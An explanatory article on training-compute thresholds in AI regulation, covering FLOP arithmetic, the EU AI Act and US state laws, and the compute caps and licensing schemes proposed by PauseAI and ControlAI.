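# Training-compute caps and licensing thresholds in plans to pause or restrict AI

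## What compute thresholds measure

A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect once the amount of arithmetic behind an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the speed of the computers that run it, passes a stated number. Developers build the leading models by training a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, on a vast body of text and other data. During training, software adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. This process consists of multiplications and additions, which a developer can count. The total is the model's training compute, and several governments now use it to decide which models deserve special attention. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) defines a threshold as a value of training compute that, once exceeded, triggers some action or requirement.

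People disagree about what action a compute threshold should trigger. Governments have so far used thresholds to make developers report on, document and assess their models. Four organisations want governments to stop some training outright or require permission for it, and each has proposed specific figures. They are PauseAI, an international campaign to halt work on the most powerful systems; ControlAI, a campaign group based in London; the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s.

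### Units and number formats

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training takes so many FLOP that people write the totals as powers of ten, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP allows ten times as much training compute as a limit of 10^25.

FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. By that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, which makes them easier to confuse. A limit on FLOP restricts how much computation goes into a model, whereas a limit on FLOP/s restricts how fast a group of chips can work, whatever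 the task.

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, or just under 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100-equivalent is that much computing speed from any type of chip. Nvidia's older A100 peaks at 312 trillion, so it counts as a little under a third of an H100. The roughly 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained OpenAI's GPT-4 equal about 7,900 H100-equivalents.

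The definition specifies "16-bit", which matters because a chip's rated speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. A chip can use 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer, and shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, gives the rule of thumb that each halving of the number's length doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. An H100 rated at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic therefore reaches about 1,980 trillion in 8-bit. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, but on a chip that has one, the same rule would put the 4-bit rating at four times the 16-bit rating. If a law capped a cluster's FLOP/s without naming a format, the amount of hardware it allowed could differ fourfold depending on which format was used to rate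 the chips.

Totals are less sensitive to number format, because an operation counts the same whether it uses 8 bits or 32. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than a 16-bit model with the same FLOP count. A developer who moves to a shorter format reaches a given FLOP limit sooner and at lower cost, but can't perform more operations within it.

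Some experimental designs reduce each parameter to about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the compute estimate for one of these, BitNet, might shrink by a factor of about 38. They base that factor on the energy each operation uses, however, and the number of operations would fall much less, since an addition still counts as one. These additions may not be floating-point operations, which are the only kind the EU's law counts. The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", and Heim recommends this wider wording so that a change in arithmetic cannot exempt a model from the law. "FLOP" below covers both.

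### Two formulas

Two short calculations turn these units into something a regulator can use. The first estimates training compute from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

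Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation, which includes the extra computation that long passages of text require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so Erben and colleagues find that the short formula is off by only about 6%. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the formula should count only the active parameters. A model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time takes a tenth of the training compute that its total size would imply.

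The second formula gives the time a run takes:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, the training time is 3.8 × 10^25 divided by (16,384 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4), which is about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. The same run would take 136 days at 20% utilisation and about 45 days at 60%. If Meta had trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken 34 days.

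The formula can also be rearranged to calculate the total compute of a past run from the chips, the hours and the utilisation, which gives a second way to measure it. Erben and colleagues prefer this hardware-based method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. The two methods usually agree, and they differ by at most a factor of two when an input has to be guessed. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10^24 run from a 10^26 run, but not to determine whether a run measured at 9 × 10^24 has exceeded a limit of 10^25. The study therefore suggests an allowed margin of error.

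The second formula also shows how a limit on speed relates to a limit on total compute. A cluster of fixed size can reach any total if it runs for long enough, so a cap on chips alone only delays a large training run. But training a leading model usually takes two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think a run of more than a year is unlikely. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would produce about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is a fair guide to the largest training run a cluster of that size can do in practice.

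Neither formula specifies which computation to count, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists. Most published estimates count only the final large training run, leaving out trial runs and later refinement, while some laws also count the refinement.

### Why regulators count computation

Ideally, a regulator worried about dangerous models would measure danger directly. But tests of what a model can do require a finished model, cover only the abilities someone thought to test, and go out of date as models improve. Computation is a cruder measure, but it has some practical advantages over tests.

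Training compute can be calculated in advance. Before committing thousands of chips for months, a developer has already decided how many parameters and tokens to use, and the first formula uses only those two numbers. Obligations can therefore begin before the model exists, which matters for precautions such as guarding against theft during training. Heim adds that developers cannot easily reduce training compute to escape regulation, because with a given method, less compute means a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can tune a model to score worse on a particular test without making it less capable in general.

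Outsiders can also roughly check how much compute a training run used. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can work out whether a run probably passed a limit without access to the model or its data. It still has to get the utilisation figure, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved, from the developer or assume one.

Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves small developers alone. The Llama run in the example above comes to about 27 million chip-hours. In 2024, Heim assumed a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which he called optimistic. At that price, the chips alone would cost about $48 million. Universities and start-ups do not undertake runs that expensive by accident, but the price of a given amount of computation falls every year, so a fixed threshold protects them less over time.

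The argument depends mostly on the last reason, that training compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes when predicting text it has not seen. The link to practical abilities is looser. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020: early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a model trained with a lot of compute is probably among the more capable ones of its time, but its compute figure is little help in predicting which particular things it can do. Heim concedes that the link between compute and capability is the most controversial part of the case for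 thresholds, and critics have attacked it.

Heim wants compute thresholds to be a first trigger for closer scrutiny, with evaluations deciding what happens next. The law-journal article calls them a filter, and Erben and colleagues would use them to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models. None of the three argues that exceeding a threshold is reason enough to forbid a model. Anyone who wants a ban at a fixed threshold can use their case for measuring compute, but needs a separate argument for the ban itself.

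### Notification, licence and prohibition

A threshold can have three different legal consequences. Under a notification rule, the developer may go ahead but must tell an authority and usually takes on further duties. Under a licensing rule, the developer may not start until the authority agrees. Under a prohibition, or hard cap, the developer may not go ahead at all.

The effect of a compute threshold depends on whether crossing it triggers notification, licensing or a prohibition. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, notification will have meant some unnecessary paperwork and licensing a delay, while under a prohibition nobody gets the model. A developer can notify the regulator after crossing the threshold, but a licence or a ban has to rely on an estimate made before training starts, and someone then has to check that the run stays within it.

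The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, which took effect in January 2025, uses compute thresholds to restrict investment but does not limit what anyone may train. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and may not make certain deals above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences.

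### Thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act, the most developed example, uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), training with at least this much compute is one sign that a model counts as "general-purpose", together with the ability to generate language, images or video and to do a wide range of tasks.

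The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much compute to train, and on Meta's cluster the run would have crossed the threshold on about the eighteenth day.

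The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text, lets the provider challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. An amending law in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged.

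These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That last power is closer to a prohibition than anything else in these laws. However, it concerns a model's availability on the European market, and the Commission must decide case by case whether to use it, since crossing the 10^25 threshold does not trigger it automatically.

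The United States had a federal threshold for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of safety tests. The general threshold was meant for future models, and no publicly known model had reached it when Heim wrote in April 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

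States kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that a state agency must review the definition by 1 January 2027.

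New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day, so in December 2026 it is law but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a substantial amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The first version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that a model's computation cost more than $100 million. The amendment dropped the cost requirement and adopted California's definition and its $500 million revenue threshold (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Older summaries of the Act still give the cost requirement. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

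These laws require paperwork, but none of them limits the size of a training run or makes a developer ask permission before starting one. Moses (2026) noted in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that, as of November 2026, California had no substantive test that a frontier model must pass before release.

All four groups would go further. PauseAI would allow no training beyond the scale of GPT-4. ControlAI would require licences above one compute threshold and impose a ban above a higher one. The Future of Life Institute would cap both the total compute used to train a model and the speed at which the finished system runs. MIRI would ban large training runs and require even fairly small groups of chips to be registered.

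## PauseAI: no training beyond the scale of GPT-4

PauseAI wants governments to stop anyone from training a general-purpose AI system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty for every United Nations member state to sign. It also urges individual governments, particularly California's, to act without waiting for the treaty. The treaty would set up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

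A system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 (one trillion) parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developer expects its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Governments would allow training beyond these limits only if someone could guarantee the system's safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never be possible, in which case the ban would be permanent. No developer can give that guarantee at present, so the three conditions work as a hard cap.

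PauseAI also proposes a separate licensing threshold below the cap. New training runs for models above "a certain size" would need the agency's approval, and PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example. Each deployment would also need approval, after tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Where the GPT-4 line came from

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published eight days after GPT-4's release. The letter, which now has more than 31,000 signatories, called on all AI laboratories to stop training such systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It gave no FLOP figure.

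Critics objected that nobody knew what the phrase meant. The Future of Life Institute replied nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that training compute was a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply to runs "exceeding some threshold", but it did not name one. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could only guess at them.

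The vagueness mattered less for a voluntary six-month pause, since only a handful of companies could train such a model and they knew who they were. PauseAI wanted a pause with no end date. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* distances itself from the six-month limit and says development should resume only after broad agreement that it can be done safely. PauseAI also wanted the pause to rest on a treaty that inspectors could enforce. Inspectors need a measurable limit, and PauseAI's proposal gave the numbers that the letter had left out.

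### Changes since 2024

In the version of 4 February 2025, which survives in a copy on another website, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the wording and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the limits of 10^12 parameters and 10^25 FLOP and the approval tier at 1 billion parameters. The third condition became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so the new condition replaced the reference to GPT-4 with a number but hardly changed the threshold.

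The 2025 revision also changed the three conditions from a test of which general systems were too powerful, as in 2024, into a definition of "general". Taken literally, that definition would make a weather-forecasting model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP general, although PauseAI says it does not want to restrict narrow systems. PauseAI replies that virtually all narrow models are too small to reach the limits, and that a powerful enough narrow model might develop dangerous abilities anyway. For example, an image generator might learn to draw pictures of working computer code.

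In a later version, dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) proposes that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The February 2025 text is the latest dated version known to contain the numbers.

The British branch puts little weight on any particular figure. Its annual review, *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), describes the goal as a global pause under an international agency and mentions no threshold. The branch generally defers to groups such as MIRI for treaty texts and enforcement details, and MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the limit PauseAI published.

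### Reasons for the figures

PauseAI gives no reason for choosing 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or 1 billion parameters. The 10^25 figure matches the notification threshold in the EU's AI Act, and PauseAI may have taken it from there.

To explain why the pause should begin now, PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people who face an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible one. On this view, if the next generation of models might be catastrophic, developers should stop at the current one, which in March 2023 meant GPT-4. In December 2026, the same argument would support a limit at or below today's much stronger models, but it gives no particular reason to return to GPT-4. Someone could defend the GPT-4 limit as a safety margin, but would then have to say how large the margin should be.

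The third condition is meant to catch small models that are dangerous, since better data, training methods and ways of running a finished model can each make a small model as capable as a larger one. PauseAI concedes that such a rule is "tricky" to enforce, because developers cannot easily predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Its concern about dangerous small models also leads it to support limits on publishing more efficient algorithms.

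PauseAI wants an approval route because researchers may need to study larger systems to learn how to make them safe, and an agency could let them do so where it was confident of the outcome. This reasoning supports having an approval process but doesn't help decide whether it should start at 1 billion parameters or at 100 billion.

### Testing the three conditions

Published estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is twice PauseAI's limit of 10^25, so a rule meant to stop systems more powerful than GPT-4 would also have prohibited training GPT-4. The hardware figures are consistent with the estimates. At 35% utilisation, the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used would pass PauseAI's limit after six weeks and reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 85 days.

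The parameter limit rarely matters for a conventional "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Researchers at DeepMind recommended in 2022 that developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a dense model reaches the limit of 10^25 FLOP with about 290 billion parameters, well below the limit of a trillion. A dense model with a trillion parameters could stay within the FLOP limit only by training on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which would waste most of its parameters.

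The parameter limit matters more for mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is under a third of PauseAI's FLOP limit, but the model exceeds the parameter limit. Moonshot could have met that limit by making the model about 4% smaller, which would probably have reduced its performance only slightly.

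The table applies the February 2025 conditions to five models, using the developers' figures except for GPT-4's size and compute. The size given for GPT-4 comes from press reports that OpenAI did not confirm.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 1.8 trillion | about 2 × 10^25 | 86.4% | all three |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% | FLOP, MMLU |
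| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 83.6% or 86.0% | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | MMLU |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 89.5% | parameters, MMLU |

DeepSeek-V3, released six weeks before PauseAI's revision, beat GPT-4's MMLU score with about a sixth of the estimated compute. Only the third condition, the one based on MMLU, would have stopped it. For an efficient developer, PauseAI's effective limit is therefore well below 10^25 FLOP, and it depends on the condition that PauseAI considers hardest to enforce.

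The MMLU condition is also open to dispute because PauseAI doesn't specify how to run the test. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.6% when it answered directly after seeing five examples, and 86.0% when it reasoned step by step first. A developer would also have to forecast the score before training, and a good-faith forecast could be off by a few points in either direction.

### The approval tier

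The 1-billion-parameter tier covers far more activity than the ban. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The ban on compute begins at about 80,000 times that total. Sixteen H100s could train the model in about two hours at peak speed, or a little over five hours at 40% utilisation. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim assumed in 2024, the run at 40% utilisation would cost about $150.

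OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, so the tier would cover models that students now train as exercises. It may also cover fine-tuning, because PauseAI refers to "new training runs of AI models above a certain size" without saying whether fine-tuning an existing model counts. Many hobbyists fine-tune models of 7 billion parameters or more on a single chip. The tier also does not exempt narrow systems, some of which exceed a billion parameters.

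PauseAI's main argument about enforcement does not apply to a threshold this low. PauseAI reasons that large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips, so much electricity and such specialised buildings. That is true of 25,000 A100s running for three months, but not of sixteen chips running for an afternoon. An agency could still require cloud companies to ask their customers for a permit, but it would have to process a very large number of harmless applications. PauseAI offers 1 billion only as an example, and a higher figure would remove much of the difficulty.

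### The Pause Button paper

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), by a group connected with PauseAI, explains in more detail how governments could enforce a limit. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would prevent training runs above an agreed size. The project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings volunteers together for research. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* describes the group as a PauseAI team, but only one of the eight authors, PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, lists it as his affiliation. Six others are listed as independent, and the project's leader belongs to Think Safe AI.

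Al Ramiah and colleagues mention PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP only as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals, together with 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed of a cluster. They leave the choice of limits to a future governing body. The two figures would work poorly together in a ban, because a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, would pass 10^25 FLOP in three days at 40% utilisation.

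Like other supporters of thresholds, they prefer compute to capability tests, which can miss unforeseen dangers. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth of the connections between chips, which affect how much training a cluster can do in practice, but judged both too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger.

Most of the proposed mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI. The quickest to introduce is offline licensing, in which each chip can perform a set number of operations, then shuts down or slows sharply until its owner obtains a new licence. The licence can arrive on physical media if the chip has no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add this to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, though a well-funded owner might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

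A budget of this kind counts everything a chip does, including work unrelated to training. The paper's more ambitious option would measure training compute itself. Manufacturers would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its calculations. This processor would attach a digital record to each intermediate result, showing how many operations had gone into it. Adding up these records would give the total compute used to train a model, and the hardware could halt a run as it approached the limit. The design needs several more years of research.

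Other measures would apply before anyone uses a chip. Governments would set production quotas for chipmakers, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines, and an international registry would record who owned each chip. Cloud companies would check the identity and plans of large customers. The paper also discusses restricting the connections between chips to prevent large clusters, but says this probably wouldn't work for long. DeepMind researchers showed in 2025 that developers can spread training across distant machines with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

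PauseAI published a fixed figure, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any such figure to go out of date. They propose that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches the earlier state of the art with less compute. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and a generous safety margin. DeepSeek-V3's MMLU result alone would have justified cutting a 10^25 limit to about 1.6 × 10^24 by the end of 2024.

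## ControlAI: licences from 10^25 FLOP and a ban above 10^27

ControlAI would let companies train models beyond the scale of GPT-4 with a regulator's permission, and would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times PauseAI's limit. These rules are part of a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for at least 20 years. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024), whose lead author, Andrea Miotti, heads ControlAI, divides the plan into three phases. In Phase 0, individual countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators. Phase 1 would add international institutions so that the restrictions could survive rivalry between states. Phase 2 would be a period of research into powerful AI that people can control. The plan's current figures come from an April 2025 revision.

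### The four limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists four compute limits for ControlAI's. Two apply to the total compute used to train a model, and two apply to the speed of a group of chips.

| What the limit covers | Licence needed above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
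| Speed of a cluster or data centre | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100s) |

The H100 counts assume 16-bit ratings, but ControlAI doesn't specify a number format, and using 8-bit ratings would halve the counts. A hundred H100s fill about thirteen standard servers, so the lower speed limit would apply to some university clusters as well as commercial data centres.

ControlAI repeats both licensing figures in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, and in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for any country. In both, it asks national governments to act on their own, which places the licences in Phase 0.

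The evidence for the two bans is weaker. Neither the submission nor the brief mentions a prohibition at 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s, so both figures depend on the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, who do not assign them to a phase. A worldwide ban would fit Phase 1, which could explain why ControlAI left it out of its requests to single governments. It may also have wanted a simpler request for legislators.

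### How the licences would work

From 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. ControlAI wants governments to turn these institutes into independent regulators that can grant or refuse licences. For the United States, it proposes a commission like the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. The president would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the commission. The AI Action Plan that the White House published four months later included no such body.

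A developer planning a run above 10^25 FLOP would need a training licence. To apply, the developer would give the regulator a detailed plan for managing the risks of building the model and deploying it for its intended use, including a procedure for shutting the model down if the risks became unacceptable. In the international brief, ControlAI adds that the plan must match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where leading companies promised to define intolerable risks and hold back models that posed them. The regulator would decide on the application and supervise the model during training and after release.

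ControlAI does not specify how small the remaining risk must be. The standard may in practice come from a separate rule in both documents, which would bar anyone from developing a system with dangerous capabilities without a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the system will not use those capabilities. A regulator that accepted a shutdown plan and test results would approve a good deal of training above 10^25 FLOP, but the licensing threshold would work almost like a ban if the regulator demanded something close to proof.

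The compute licence applies to whoever operates the chips. Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, as banks must under "know-your-customer" rules. The licence depends only on computing speed, so a data centre that only ran finished models would need one too. ControlAI does not say whether a cloud company with several small sites should count their combined speed.

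The application licence has no FLOP threshold. A company that wanted to build a product on a licensed model would declare the product's purpose and the sectors that would use it. If the product closely resembled one that already had a licence and did not make the model significantly more capable, the regulator would approve it automatically. A medical product would still need approval from the health authorities.

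ControlAI says that every application needs a licence, and that an increase in capability only rules out automatic approval. A company that used a licensed model to answer customers' questions about their electricity bills would probably get automatic approval, while one that trained the same model further until it could plan laboratory experiments would probably face a full review. Koopmanschap and Barten instead record "capability-increasing modifications" as the trigger for this licence.

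A FLOP trigger would suit this stage badly, because post-training can add abilities to a model for a small fraction of its original compute. The licence also stops a developer from training a general-purpose model, winning approval for one harmless use and then selling it for others. But it would require a very large number of applications, since a great many products now use models above 10^25 FLOP. The scheme would be workable only if nearly all of these applications qualified for automatic approval, and ControlAI offers no test for what counts as a significant increase in capability.

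Regardless of compute, ControlAI would ban AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, AI that can escape the environment its developer has set for it, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Under ControlAI's brief, the regulator could withdraw an offender's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

The ban on AI improving AI drew objections when the plan came out. One reader of the summary of *A Narrow Path* said the ban would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that it covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and did not apply to code written by people. Another reader pointed out that training is mathematical optimisation, so the definition would include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful modern system. On that reading, a developer who used one model to help build another could break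 the law with a training run far below 10^25 FLOP.

An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model or application to be shut down. Scientists from leading universities would advise the board, and in the United States it would also consult industry, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. ControlAI calls the arrangement flexible but doesn't specify when the thresholds would be reviewed or how they should change as algorithms improve.

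### Why limit speed as well as total compute

ControlAI explains what each licence is for but does not derive the numbers. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act. ControlAI says the 10^17 FLOP/s threshold is meant to prevent people from misusing large-scale computing power for unregulated AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten list the two bans without giving reasons.

A limit on speed makes up for a weakness in limits on total compute, which depend on the developer's forecast and on monitoring during the run to be enforced. An inspector can count the equipment that determines a cluster's speed at any time, even when no one is training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole analysis on the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control before someone uses it, which also supports limiting speed. There is an American precedent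 in President Biden's 2023 order, which required owners to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, ten times the speed in ControlAI's ban.

The two kinds of limit fit together neatly. Dividing each total by the matching speed gives the time a cluster at the speed limit would need to reach the limit on training compute:

10^25 FLOP / 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds

10^27 FLOP / 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds

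That is about 3.2 years if the chips run at peak speed throughout. At 40% utilisation it is 7.9 years, far longer than any developer spends on a training run.

A cluster just below the compute-licence threshold could perform only about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. To reach 10^25 FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 800 H100s, roughly eight times that threshold. Almost anyone who needed a training licence would therefore be using chips the regulator already knew about, from an operator that kept a record of its customers. A developer who lied about the size of a run would also have to deceive the data centre or find one willing to help.

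By the same arithmetic, the ban on cluster speed is stricter than the ban on total training compute. At 40% utilisation, the fastest legal cluster would reach about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in four months and 1.3 × 10^26 in a year, which is an eighth of the prohibited 10^27. The ban on the total would matter if developers linked several clusters, because ten at the maximum speed could pass 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months.

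A limit on cluster speed creates a "breakout time" for AI training. In nuclear arms control, this term means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break its commitments. Inspectors want it to be long enough for other governments to notice and respond. Under ControlAI's figures, the breakout time for a developer with a single legal cluster would be several years.

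Miotti and colleagues may have chosen the figures with a breakout time in mind, or they may have picked round powers of ten. ControlAI presents 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s side by side without connecting them. The match between the two pairs is weaker evidence of design than it looks, because each ban is a hundred times the corresponding licensing threshold, so both pairs must give the same 10^8 seconds.

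Unlike a limit on training compute, a speed limit also restricts the running of finished models. At two operations per active parameter for each token and 10% utilisation, a cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s could produce about 5 million tokens per second from a model with 100 billion active parameters. That is enough to run 100,000 copies at once, each producing 50 tokens per second. The limit would prevent much larger concentrations in one place, but an operator could still run a very large number of copies.

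A ban at 10^19 FLOP/s would require changes to existing data centres. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B exceeded that limit by about 60% in 2024, and companies have since built much larger ones. Their owners would have to divide them up or switch off most of the chips. The cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4 would have been just within the limit.

### Lower limits in 2023

Miotti had earlier proposed much stricter rules. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) advised governments, ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which it describes as "around the size of ChatGPT". OpenAI never published the training compute of the model behind the first ChatGPT, but its predecessor GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the comparison is plausible. GPT-4, which was already on sale, had used about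 twenty times the proposed limit.

The paper proposed dividing AI development into three bands. Work below a "danger threshold" would continue as before. Above it, a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure international laboratory, could build AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.) MAGIC would also set the thresholds and revise them as new techniques appeared.

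Most of Miotti's reasons for 10^24 are signs that AGI was close. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. These points support an early cap, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 just as well. The only reason that helps to justify the specific number is that the vast majority of AI development used far less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap there would not have affected most developers.

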